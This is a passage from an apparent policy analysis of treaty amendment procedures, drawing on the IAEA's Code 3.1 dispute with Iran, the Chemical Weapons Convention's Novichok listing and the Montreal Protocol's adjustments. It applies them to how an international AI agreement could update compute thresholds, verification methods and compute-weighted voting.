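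The discovery of an enrichment plant near Qom in 2009 made the disagreement more serious. Under the original text, Iran could have built most of the plant before it had to tell the inspectors. James Acton argued in a 2009 Carnegie Endowment analysis that Iran had broken its obligations no matter when it started building. If construction began before March 2007, as the United States claimed, Iran was still applying the modified text. If it began later, Iran was still bound by that text because it couldn't return to the old one without the IAEA's agreement.

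Lawyers did not all agree. The IAEA's legal adviser told its Board in March 2009 that Iran's conduct was "inconsistent with its obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements", but he found it "difficult to conclude" that following the earlier version in itself breached the safeguards agreement. *Iran nuclear program* (Mercille, 2009) reposts the Gareth Porter article that quotes both remarks. The legal scholar Dan Joyner went further and argued that Subsidiary Arrangements may have no binding force, while Acton regarded them as contracts (Arms Control Wonk, *Acton vs Joyner*, 2010).

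Iran later applied the modified code again under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped in February 2021. It now says that the code was a voluntary measure tied to that deal, which the United States left in 2018, and "does not constitute a safeguards obligation". The IAEA's Board rejected this view in June 2026 by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. Its resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), stresses that Iran cannot amend or suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally and is legally obliged to apply the code. In September 2026, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) repeated that Iran is legally obliged to apply the code.

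Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that doesn't apply the modified code. The IAEA reports that it has received no early design information for any of the new reactors Iran has announced. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), four Western governments complain that Iran keeps developing new facilities.

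The dispute over the code accounts for only a small part of the access inspectors have lost in Iran since June 2025. Israeli and American attacks on nuclear sites, and Iran's suspension of cooperation, have stopped nearly all inspections. In November 2026 the IAEA was still asking to return to key sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The years before the attacks are therefore better evidence of what happens when one state goes back to an old reporting rule.

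Code 3.1 had no opt-out, and Iran had accepted the modified text before it tried to withdraw. If Iran had formally opted out in 2003, it would have avoided the legal argument, but inspectors would have known no more about new facilities. An AI treaty should say whether a state that has accepted a change can return to the earlier text, and whether technical details are as binding as the articles, as they are under SOLAS.

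### Limits and methods of checking

Some amendments change what a treaty limits, such as the size of a training run. Others change how inspectors check compliance, such as what states must declare or which sensors they must allow. Opt-outs from limits cause fewer problems for verification. If a state rejects a lower limit but still declares its runs, inspectors can check it against the old limit and tell the other states how far it exceeds the new one. If it rejects a new method of checking, inspectors may be unable to confirm that it keeps even the limits it has accepted.

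The lower threshold in the first example did so much damage because one number served as both the limit and the reporting level. Scher and colleagues use separate numbers, banning runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring them from 10^22. If the parties to such an agreement lowered the ban to 2 × 10^23 and A objected, A's run of 5 × 10^23 would be lawful, but inspectors would still monitor it. A treaty could make this explicit by letting states opt out of a limit only if they keep reporting at the new level. The objecting state would give up some commercial secrecy in return for its exemption.

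Inspections can be useful without being perfect. In the payoff example with d = 2, a state should follow the rule only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. Suppose it starts at 40% and inspectors then find no violation. If their method catches a share q of violations and never raises a false alarm, the state's estimate rises to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6(1 − q))

This estimate passes 50% once q exceeds one third. A method that catches 90% of violations would raise it to 87%. If the rival had rejected that method and the older one caught only 10%, the estimate would be 43%, and the state would do better to ignore the rule.

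Opt-outs from checking methods also produce more combinations of rules than opt-outs from thresholds. Five successive cuts to a threshold can leave states with at most six different limits, but five unrelated changes to checking methods can leave them with up to 32 different sets of rules.

Some differences in method are harmless, such as a state keeping an older type of sensor that measures the same thing equally well. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter and binds every party to technical changes in its verification rules once they are approved. Leading AI states may resist such a rule, since new methods often mean more intrusive inspections, and a quarter of non-nuclear-armed states still have no Additional Protocol.

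### How much time inspectors need

The best argument for a long delay before a new rule binds is that inspectors may have to build equipment, train staff and agree on access before they can check compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that verification is probably feasible for many agreements, even if states need it very soon. But the vast majority of the methods it reviews need years of research before they can be used, and some cooperation from the states under inspection.

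Other changes need much less preparation. The times in the table are rough judgments and assume that states cooperate.

| Change | What inspectors need | Likely preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit, still above the reporting level | A new number in existing checks | Weeks |
| Lower reporting level | More declarations, staff and site visits | Months |
| External sensors at existing data centres | Working devices and agreement on installing them | Months to years |
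| Security features built into chips | Tested designs, and new chips where the old ones are insecure | Years |
| New test of a model's behaviour | Agreement on what the result means | Hard to predict |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that external devices could be added to existing chips, whereas relying on the chips' own security features may mean replacing insecure chips. Compute limits are easier to change because compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", according to earlier research quoted in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Tests of model behaviour are much less settled, since small changes to a prompt can change the result.

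Lowering the reporting level creates more work for inspectors than it might seem to, because they would have to know about much smaller data centres, of which there are probably many more. If a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, a 90-day run needs about 130 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP but only about 26 to reach 2 × 10^23.

An 18-month delay is too short to invent a new verification method, but far longer than inspectors need to apply a new threshold. States could fund the research before adopting a rule that depends on it, and set different notice periods for different kinds of amendment. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise thresholds as often as "every couple of months". If revisions came every two months, an 18-month delay would leave nine pending at any time.

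### Training runs already under way

A long notice period also gives developers time to finish large training runs before a limit takes effect. Eighteen months is enough for six consecutive three-month runs. Developers who expect a lower limit may start runs earlier than planned, so the amendment could increase large-scale training in the short term.

How much this matters depends on how the treaty treats runs that have already started. Suppose states adopt the new threshold of 2 × 10^23 FLOP on 1 January 2028 and it becomes binding on 1 July 2029. Three developers each plan a run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, spread evenly over six months.

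| Rule | Run finished in March 2029 | Run with one month left | Run with five months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt every run begun before 1 July 2029 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Count only operations after that date | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Count all operations of runs still under way | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Cover every model above the threshold, whenever trained | Covered | Covered | Covered |

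The start-date exemption resembles the SOLAS rule for ships whose keels are already laid. It is predictable, and states may be less likely to object to an amendment that spares their companies' current projects. But a six-month run begun the day before the limit takes effect would extend the effective delay from 18 months to 24. The exemption may also matter more for AI than for ships, because developers can copy an exempt model or train it further.

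Counting all operations closes most of that gap but disrupts projects that were lawful when they began. That disruption is easier to justify when the treaty requires monitoring than when it bans the run, since a developer can accept inspectors halfway through without losing its work. Covering every existing model removes the reason to hurry, but inspectors would need records from before they had the right to ask for them.

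If the treaty doesn't specify whether a new rule covers runs started before the rule took effect, the default under Article 28 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* is that a treaty doesn't bind a party in relation to acts that took place, or situations that ended, before it entered into force for that party. A finished run would therefore normally be exempt. The new rule would probably apply to a run still in progress, but the article doesn't settle how to count the operations already performed.

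Any rule based on dates requires inspectors to know when a run began. The modified Code 3.1 suggests a way to ensure this, which is to make developers declare a run when they decide to start it. A report shortly before a model's release would come too late.

Opt-outs complicate the dates further. If a state objects to an amendment and withdraws its objection two years later, an exemption for earlier runs could cover every run its developers started in those two years. The treaty could prevent this by exempting only runs started before the amendment entered into force generally. A state that joined late would then have to bring any later run still under way into line.

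## The Chemical Weapons Convention's simplified change procedure

A technical change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's annexes binds either all parties or none, so the parties can't end up with different versions. The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It entered into force in April 1997 and has 193 parties, whose facilities are inspected by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention's Annex on Chemicals contains three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 lists chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons.

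### The steps and their deadlines

Changing the main articles is very difficult. Under Article XV, at least a third of the parties must support holding a conference on the amendment. At that conference, a majority of all parties must vote for it and none may vote against. It enters into force only after every state that voted for it has ratified it.

Technical changes to the annexes follow a simplified procedure. Any party may propose one, and the OPCW's Director-General sends the text to all the others.

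| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate what the change would mean for the convention | Director-General | Up to 60 days after receiving the proposal |
| Recommend adopting or rejecting it | Executive Council, a body of 41 member states | Up to 90 days after "its receipt" |
| Object to the recommendation | Any party | 90 days after receiving the recommendation |
| Wait for entry into force | All parties | 180 days after the Director-General notifies them of approval, unless the Council recommends or the parties decide on another period |

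If nobody objects and each step takes the full time, the change binds all parties after 60 + 90 + 90 + 180 = 420 days, or almost 14 months. But the Council's 90 days run from "its receipt", which could mean receipt of the proposal or of the Director-General's evaluation. If it means the proposal, the 60 days fall inside the Council's 90 and the total is 360 days. The OPCW seems to read it that way. The only time the Council considered new chemicals for Schedule 1, it dealt with two proposals 90 and 88 days after their submission.

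Only the 90-day objection window has a fixed length. The Director-General can finish the evaluation early, and the Council can shorten its review and recommend a shorter wait before entry into force. If the evaluation, the review and the final wait took 30 days each, an unopposed change would take 180 days. A SOLAS amendment, by comparison, takes at least 24 months from the formal proposal.

### What the parties can't change this way

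The simplified procedure is only for changes "of an administrative or technical nature". Parties must use it for every change to the Annex on Chemicals, so a state can't demand the harder procedure by arguing that adding a chemical is a political decision.

Besides the main articles, the procedure excludes the subjects on which governments have the most to fear from inspectors. These are the general principles for handling confidential information, the measures that protect sensitive sites during inspections, and the rules on challenge inspections, in which one party demands an inspection of another at short notice, along with the definitions that relate only to those inspections.

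An AI treaty would probably have similar exclusions for rules on surprise visits to data centres and on protecting model weights. It would also need to specify that its compute thresholds fall under the simplified procedure. Otherwise, a state that disliked a lower threshold could argue that the change isn't technical because it affects which of its companies the treaty covers.

### What happens after an objection

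Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one objection from any party stops the change for everyone, whereas under SOLAS an objection exempts only the government that makes it. The change then waits until the Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all members, decides on it at its next session. A party can also object when the Council recommends rejecting a proposal, and the Conference then has to consider that proposal too.

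The Conference seeks consensus on matters of substance. If it can't reach one, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours for a last attempt, after which two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. An objecting state can therefore delay a change but can't block it alone. The delay gives that state no lead over its rival, because the old rule still applies to both, as it would after a veto. An approved change becomes binding on the same day for every party, including the one that objected. This is a Hard Majority procedure in the terms of the survey of environmental treaties.

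An outvoted state can withdraw before a change binds it, because withdrawal takes 90 days' notice and an approved change normally takes 180 days to enter into force. The state has to claim that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it makes that judgment itself. A state that withdrew over a change covering a nerve agent would look as if it wanted to keep the agent. Leaving an AI treaty to train larger models would probably carry less stigma, so the threat to leave would be more credible.

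### The Novichok proposals

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English town of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. The British government blamed Russia, which denied involvement. At the end of June Dawn Sturgess, a woman in nearby Amesbury, sprayed herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same kind of agent, and she died in July.

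The Convention's schedules listed no Novichok agents. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) explain in *Updating the CWC* that Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations because they feared revealing their intelligence sources and spreading knowledge of the chemicals. The drafters of an AI annex could face the same choice, since a detailed public test for dangerous abilities may also teach people what to look for.

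Diplomats started discussing a change within weeks. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that Guatemala raised the possibility on 4 April 2018, and that two weeks later Russia itself asked the Director-General to draft a change. But only a party can make a formal proposal, and none did until 16 October, when the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks.

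Russia submitted its own proposal, with five elements, on 29 November. Two covered a small part of the families in the joint proposal, and a third was a single Novichok that the joint proposal had left out. The fourth consisted of carbamates, a different kind of nerve agent that the United States had researched but never made into weapons. The fifth was a group of chemicals that some sources describe as alternative structures for Novichoks. OPCW staff concluded that this group didn't meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

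On 14 January 2019 the Executive Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not oppose it. On 25 February the Council voted against the Russian proposal, largely because its last element was disputed and Russia had submitted all the elements as a single package. On 9 April, a few days before the deadline for objections to the joint proposal, Russia objected to it, and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian proposal. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference in November.

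Russia then suggested merging the two texts. The sponsors of the joint proposal insisted on separate decisions. In September Russia dropped the disputed element, and on 27 November the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. No delegation asked to speak, and the formal proceedings took a few seconds, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019).

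### What each step cost

The table follows the joint proposal. The official dates are in the Conference's two decisions, the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), and in a later OPCW note, *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

| Stage | Ended | Days | Limit under Article XV |
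|---|---|---|---|
| From the Salisbury attack to a formal proposal | 16 October 2018 | 226 | None |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 59 | 60 |
| Rest of the Council's review | 14 January 2019 | 31 | 90 from the proposal, on the shorter reading |
| Objection window, until Russia objected | 9 April 2019 | 85 | 90 |
| Wait for the Conference's decision | 27 November 2019 | 232 | Next session |
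| Notification of all parties | 10 December 2019 | 13 | None |
| Wait for entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 180 | 180, unless changed |
| **Total from the proposal** | | **600** | |

Counting from the attack, the total was 826 days, or about 27 months.

Without an objection, the joint proposal could have entered into force around 11 October 2019, so Russia's objection delayed it by 240 days. The timing was fairly lucky, because the Conference meets once a year and an objection made just after a session would have delayed the change by almost 12 months.

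Russia's objection to the joint proposal also gained it less than it might seem. Schedule 1 now includes the extra Novichok and the carbamates from Russia's own proposal, but Burundi's objection alone would have put that proposal before the Conference. Russia probably hoped that objecting to the joint proposal would let it bargain over the two together. The Conference did adopt both texts with one fall of the gavel, but only after Russia had given up the disputed element.

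The delay had some benefit. Russia took more than five months after its objection to drop that element, so an earlier meeting would probably have ended in a vote rather than consensus. The sponsors might well have won that vote, and the Conference was prepared to vote on other matters. On the day it adopted the Novichok changes, the United States called for a roll-call vote on the disputed budget.

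The Director-General's evaluation was probably the most useful of the short steps. It gave the Council a technical reason to reject the last Russian element, and Russia took it into account in its revised proposal. If a state proposed a new compute threshold under an AI treaty, the treaty's technical staff could use the same 60 days to estimate which models the threshold would cover.

The Conference could have shortened the final 180 days but didn't. Governments needed time to find out which of their laboratories worked with the new chemicals and to prepare declarations. The OPCW published revised guidance for them five weeks after the notification. A few months' notice seems reasonable for that work, although the Government of Canada's treaty record, *Amendments to the Convention* (2021), lists the changes as in force for Canada only from 5 February 2021.

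### What was missing in the meantime

The delay did less harm than it could have, because the convention bans any use of a toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on a schedule. Poisoning someone with a Novichok was already a breach in 2018. But until June 2020, states didn't have to declare laboratories that made Novichoks, and inspectors had no right to visit them routinely.

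Costanzi and Koblentz note that states don't have to declare facilities that they dismantled before the changes took effect. In April 2018, a month after the British accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish a research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say Novichok development began. If the demolition was complete by June 2020, Russia would never have to declare the site under the new rules. Russia attributed the decision to the destruction of its declared weapons stockpile, so the timing may be a coincidence. But a long, predictable delay gives anyone with something to hide time to remove it. An AI developer could likewise close or convert a data centre before a new reporting duty began.

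Two months after the parties closed the first gap, the new list proved incomplete too. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Kelle reports that tests requested by Germany found a nerve agent that was on none of the schedules, with a structure that combined features of several chemicals the parties had just added. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz had recommended that the parties add the whole family around the single Novichok in Russia's proposal, as well as another Novichok family still missing from the schedules.

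### Three rounds of changes in 23 years

By the middle of 2020 the parties had used the simplified procedure to change the annexes three times.

| In force | What changed |
|---|---|
| 31 October 1999 | Easier transfers of tiny amounts of saxitoxin |
| 31 January 2005 | Rules on former chemical weapons factories |
| 7 June 2020 | Four new entries in Schedule 1 |

Saxitoxin is a natural poison on Schedule 1 that laboratories also use for peaceful work. OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) describes a two-day seminar the OPCW held in September 1998 on these uses and how the transfer rules affected them. About 13 months later, a new paragraph took effect, and OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* includes it in the consolidated treaty text. The paragraph deals with transfers of five milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes, according to New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs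 & Trade's *Change to Section B of Part VI*. United Nations' *Addenda to Statements of Treaties and International Agreements* records the 2005 change.

The Novichok amendment was only the first change to the treaty's lists of chemicals, though Costanzi and Koblentz call it the first modification of the treaty. In *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List*, Sanders-Zakre (2019) more precisely describes the Council's decision as the first approval of a change to Schedule 1.

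The parties have made only three rounds of changes in 23 years, partly because the convention's general ban covers new chemicals automatically. But they were also slow to act when they had a reason to. A former Soviet chemist published structures for the Novichoks about ten years before the Salisbury attack. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011 and couldn't verify what the agents were, because publications contradicted one another and contained almost no experimental data. No party proposed a change until after the attack. A similar delay would be dangerous in an AI treaty, where the parties would want to change a threshold before a model caused harm.

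### How the procedure would work for AI

The table compares the procedure's possible timetables with the growth in AI time horizons, using the slow and fast doubling times given earlier. The timetables start at the formal proposal, so they exclude drafting.

| Timetable | Days | Growth at 4-month doubling | Growth at 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unopposed, with 30 days for every step except the 90-day window | 180 | 2.8x | 1.8x |
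| Unopposed, Council's 90 days include the evaluation | 360 | 7.8x | 3.2x |
| Unopposed, all deadlines added together | 420 | 11x | 3.9x |
| Novichok joint proposal | 600 | 30x | 7x |

Even with the objection, the Novichok change took about four months less than the SOLAS minimum of 24 months. Much of the difference comes from the deadlines for the Director-General and the Council, which prevent a proposal from waiting years for a decision. But a normal, uncontested change still takes about a year. If states lowered a compute threshold annually, each new threshold would become binding around the time they proposed the next one.

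The main advantage for AI is uniformity. A leading AI state couldn't exempt itself from a lower threshold and keep training while its rivals stopped, and inspectors would check every country against the same rules. Barring objections, each change would also take effect for everyone on a known date.

That uncertainty could be large, since any party can send a change to the Conference by objecting to it. A state with almost no AI development could hold up a threshold for most of a year, for its own reasons or as a favour to an ally. If states objected to most changes, 600 days would be a better guide to the usual delay than 360. An AI treaty could reduce the problem by requiring several objections, or by calling a special session within 30 days of an objection. With a 30-day wait, the Novichok change would have taken 398 days instead of 600, but the parties would have had much less time to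 negotiate, and the Conference would have had to vote more often.

Voting on changes works only if the outvoted states stay in the treaty. That was relatively easy to achieve with the Novichok agents. The OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful uses for them, Russia said it had never researched them, and using them was already illegal. Listing them harmed no state's important industries. A lower compute threshold could impose large losses on the leading AI states and their companies. Those states could threaten to withdraw, and the other parties would probably look for a text they could accept rather than outvote them. The United States and China might then have something close to a veto in practice, although the written rule would give them none.

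Scher and colleagues cite the convention's separate treatment of technical changes as a possible model and suggest that their draft AI agreement could include similar language. Under another draft, *Article XIV* from If Anyone Builds It, a change recommended by the Executive Council passes if no party rejects it within 90 days, much as under the convention. But that draft provides no further step after a rejection, so a single party could block a change permanently.

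## Weighted votes and majority decisions that bind everyone

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party, however small, can delay a change for everyone. Two other designs avoid this. In the first, an adopted change fails only if the combined weight of the objecting states passes a threshold, as with ship tonnage under SOLAS. In the second, a qualified majority adopts a change that binds every party, with no window for objections. The first design depends on a reliable measure of weight, which is much harder to find for AI than for registered ships, and the second depends on outvoted states staying in the treaty.

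### How the Montreal Protocol adjusts its limits

The 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* uses the second design for some of its rules. It limits the production and consumption of chemicals such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators and spray cans. An amendment to the protocol can add new chemicals, but it binds only the states that ratify it. An "adjustment" changes the limits on chemicals that are already listed, and it binds every party.

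Adjustments are based on regular scientific and technical assessments. Article 2, in the text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry, requires the secretariat to send any proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment. That majority must include more than half of the developing countries that have special terms under Article 5, and more than half of the other parties.

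The UN Secretary-General then notifies all parties, and the adjustment enters into force six months later unless the decision sets another date. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the clause that makes these decisions "binding on all Parties". A government that dislikes the result can avoid it only by withdrawing from the protocol, which takes a year. An outvoted state can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention before a change binds it, but it usually can't leave the Montreal Protocol in time. The protocol's new limits often start some years later, however.

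Under the original voting rule, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least 50% of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the largest consumers could defeat an adjustment if together they held more than half of consumption. The London Amendment of 1990, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced that test with separate majorities of developing-country parties and of all other parties, so neither group can outvote the other. About 50 parties are outside the developing-country group, so some 25 governments, an eighth of the membership, could defeat an adjustment that everyone else supported, but no single state has a veto, whatever its consumption.

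The parties adopted adjustments in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. The 1990 text, reprinted by the US Marine Mammal Commission, cut CFC production to zero, apart from an allowance for developing countries' basic needs. It also committed the parties to a review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule", and they brought the end date forward that year. Some adjustments were tiny. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, from 1995, replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the formula that caps HCFCs, a group of substitutes for CFCs. Lowering a compute threshold in an AI agreement would be a similar edit.

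The procedure is faster than ratification but slow compared with AI progress. The parties adopted the 1992 adjustments in Copenhagen that November. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the adjustments entered into force ten months later, on 22 September 1993, which means that the formal notice went out about four months after the meeting. An amendment from the same meeting, which added new chemicals, took effect in June 1994 and bound only the states that ratified it. Over ten months, AI time horizons would grow between 2.7-fold and 5.7-fold at the two doubling rates used earlier. The six months' notice before the meeting adds to the delay.

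### Why governments accepted adjustments without an opt-out

The main reason is that adjustments can change little. A government that ratified the protocol had already agreed to control each listed chemical, so a majority could only change how much of it the government could allow and by when. Extending the protocol to a new chemical required that government's own ratification. The country's companies therefore knew from the start which products were at risk.

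Governments were also protected because the parties had to seek consensus before voting, and each group of countries could block an adjustment. Developing countries received later deadlines and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the switch to other chemicals. Substitutes were becoming available, some of them from the same companies that had made CFCs. The protocol also discouraged leaving by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside it.

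As far as is known, the parties have never needed the vote. The adjustments are therefore good evidence that states will accept a majority rule with a narrow scope, but weak evidence of how a state behaves after being outvoted. The possibility of a vote may still have made consensus easier, since a lone objector knew it could lose.

An AI treaty could copy this division by letting a majority lower an existing compute threshold while requiring ratification for new kinds of duty. But tightening a CFC limit affects a chemical the treaty already covers, while lowering a compute threshold brings in models, and often companies, that it didn't cover. In that respect it is closer to listing a new chemical. The ozone limits were also heading for zero, so governments knew the worst case when they joined. A compute threshold has to keep falling for as long as algorithms improve, and no government can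 know where it will end up. A treaty could reduce that uncertainty by capping each adjustment, for example at a halving per year, and requiring ratification for anything larger.

### Counting objections by computing power

The first design could suit AI better if the leading states insist on protection. Suppose an amendment fails only if the objectors hold a set share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, mostly from customs records, that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

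Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A separate Epoch AI analysis put the share held by five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older count based on a dataset of 500 large clusters of AI chips, put the United States at about 75% of their performance and China at 15%.

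| What the treaty counts | United States | China | Can block alone at 50% | Can block alone at 33% | Can block alone at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips ended up, 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% | United States | United States | United States |
| Who owned the chips, end of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% | United States | United States | United States |
| Where large clusters stood, early 2025 | About 75% | 15% | United States | United States | United States and China |

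The United States can block alone on every row. At 33%, nobody else can block, because on the first row all the other countries together hold only 28%. In practice, the rule would be an American veto rather than a collective safeguard.

China has a veto only at the 15% threshold, and only on the oldest count. On the first row it would need allies with another 5%. To give China a veto by itself, the threshold would have to fall to about 10%, which would also let many other combinations of states block decisions, since countries other than the two leaders hold 18%. If the aim is to protect both leading states, it is simpler to name them, as one draft AI agreement does by giving the United States and China a veto.

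Weighted votes give the leading state more power when the treaty uses them to adopt changes than when it uses them only to count objections. With 72% of the total weight, the United States could reach a two-thirds majority alone, and its decision would bind everyone else. If the treaty weighted only objections, the United States could keep the old rule but could not write a new one by itself.

The first design also needs a clause binding objectors that fall short of the threshold. SOLAS exempts them. If an AI treaty did the same, China could object with its 10%, fail to stop the amendment and still be exempt from it, while the United States was bound. The threshold was supposed to prevent that one-sided result.

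### Where the chips stand and who owns them

Suppose an American cloud company runs a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese AI developer. The treaty would credit the computing power to Malaysia if it went by location, to the United States if it went by ownership, and to China if it went by use.

Measuring computing power by location suits inspections, because only the host government can let inspectors into the building. Measuring it by ownership shows which government can give orders to the company. Measuring it by use is most relevant to a safety treaty, because it shows who trains the models, but use is also the hardest to measure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented computing power to the cloud company that owns the chips, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of theirs, barely appear. It also leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad,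 which US export rules generally permit.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) splits the AI supply chain into 137 elements and compares where companies have their headquarters with where the work takes place. Swiss-based companies hold nine recorded positions, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither the location of a company's headquarters nor the location of the work is enough to show that a government controls the activity.

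The American veto is the same today whether votes are weighted by where data centres are or by who owns them. The choice matters more to countries that host foreign data centres. If a small Gulf or Asian state attracted enough American-owned data centres to reach 15% of the total, a location rule would let it block an amendment on its own, possibly at the request of the companies that built them.

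China's power to block decisions depends as much on the unit used to weight votes as on the location. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that used the October data, reports that China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of their computing power, because its chips are weaker on average. China could therefore block decisions if the treaty weighted votes by number of chips and set the blocking threshold at 15%. Measured by the electricity the chips use, its share is around 11%, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Negotiators from both countries would know these figures, so a dispute about units would be about whether China gets a veto.

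### Old data, hidden clusters and inflated shares

Any register of computing power goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the past 12 months account for about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5), so a share calculated a year ago leaves out more than half of what exists now.

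This can change who has a veto. If China held 10% a year ago and then received a share s of new computing power, its share today would be

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × s

It would reach 15% after one year if s were just over 18%. That looks unlikely for now, since the American share of new computing power has been rising. According to Banyan Hill, that share was between 60 and 63% each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. But Europe 2031 assumes that China will own about 15% of the world's total computing power by 2031, which would put it at about the threshold.

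The United States also influences how many votes China gets. The Taiwanese report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) attributes part of China's low share of AI computing power to US export controls. A government that can restrict its rival's chip purchases can keep the rival below a blocking threshold, so the rival would have good reason to reject such a voting rule.

Hidden chips make the numbers less certain. Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out chips smuggled into China, which it estimates in another report at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were roughly a quarter of the world total then, so the total was around 20 million. Adding the median estimate would raise China's ownership share from about 5% to 8%, and adding the highest would raise it to 12%. Neither reaches 15%, but the highest estimate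 plus undeclared domestic clusters might.

Official statistics can't settle the matter. Juniewicz (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because so little information is public.

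Weighting votes by chips would also give governments a reason to declare as many as possible, including planned or obsolete ones, whereas inspections give them a reason to hide chips. At least one public ranking already appears to overcount. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, published by the data-centre company TRG Datacenters, credits the United States with the equivalent of 39.7 million H100s. This is about twice the world's stock at the end of 2025, so it probably includes sites that companies had only announced.

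The two incentives could partly cancel out if the treaty counted only chips that inspectors had verified as installed and working. A state with a secret cluster would then get no votes for it. Membership fees in proportion to weight would discourage inflated claims, although they would do little to deter a government that wanted a veto. The larger problem is that inspectors would need a complete register of chips before the first vote, and the treaty is supposed to create that register.

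### Headcount, weight or a double majority

The table compares three ways to adopt an amendment that binds everyone, assuming 150 parties and the October 2026 shares by location. The double majority, the kind the Montreal Protocol started with, requires two thirds of states that together hold half of the weight.

| | Headcount: two thirds of states | Compute weight: two thirds of computing power | Double majority: two thirds of states and half of computing power |
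|---|---|---|---|
| Who can adopt | Any 100 states | The United States alone | 100 states including the United States |
| Who can block | 51 states | The United States alone | 51 states, or the United States alone |
| Speed | Quick to adopt, but leading states may leave | As quick as Washington wants | Slowest, since it needs a broad coalition and Washington |
| Protection of leading states | None | Full for the United States, none for China | A veto for the United States, none for China |
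| Fairness to the rest | Equal votes | Almost no say | A say in every change, but no way around an American refusal |

Giving each state one vote seems the fastest and most equal option, but the resulting changes may have little effect. A hundred states with almost no AI development could lower the compute threshold in an afternoon, but if the United States then withdrew, the new threshold would cover little of what it was meant to cover. If votes were instead weighted by compute, the other 149 parties would be accepting in advance whatever the United States decided, and few governments would sign such a treaty.

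The double majority is the most balanced of the three, but it still allows China to be outvoted. The later Montreal formula, which requires a majority in each of two groups, can fix this if the first group contains only the leading AI states. If that group is just the United States and China, a majority requires both, so each has a veto. If it grew to five members, three of them could outvote either country. The threshold separating the two groups would therefore be one of the most contested numbers in the treaty.

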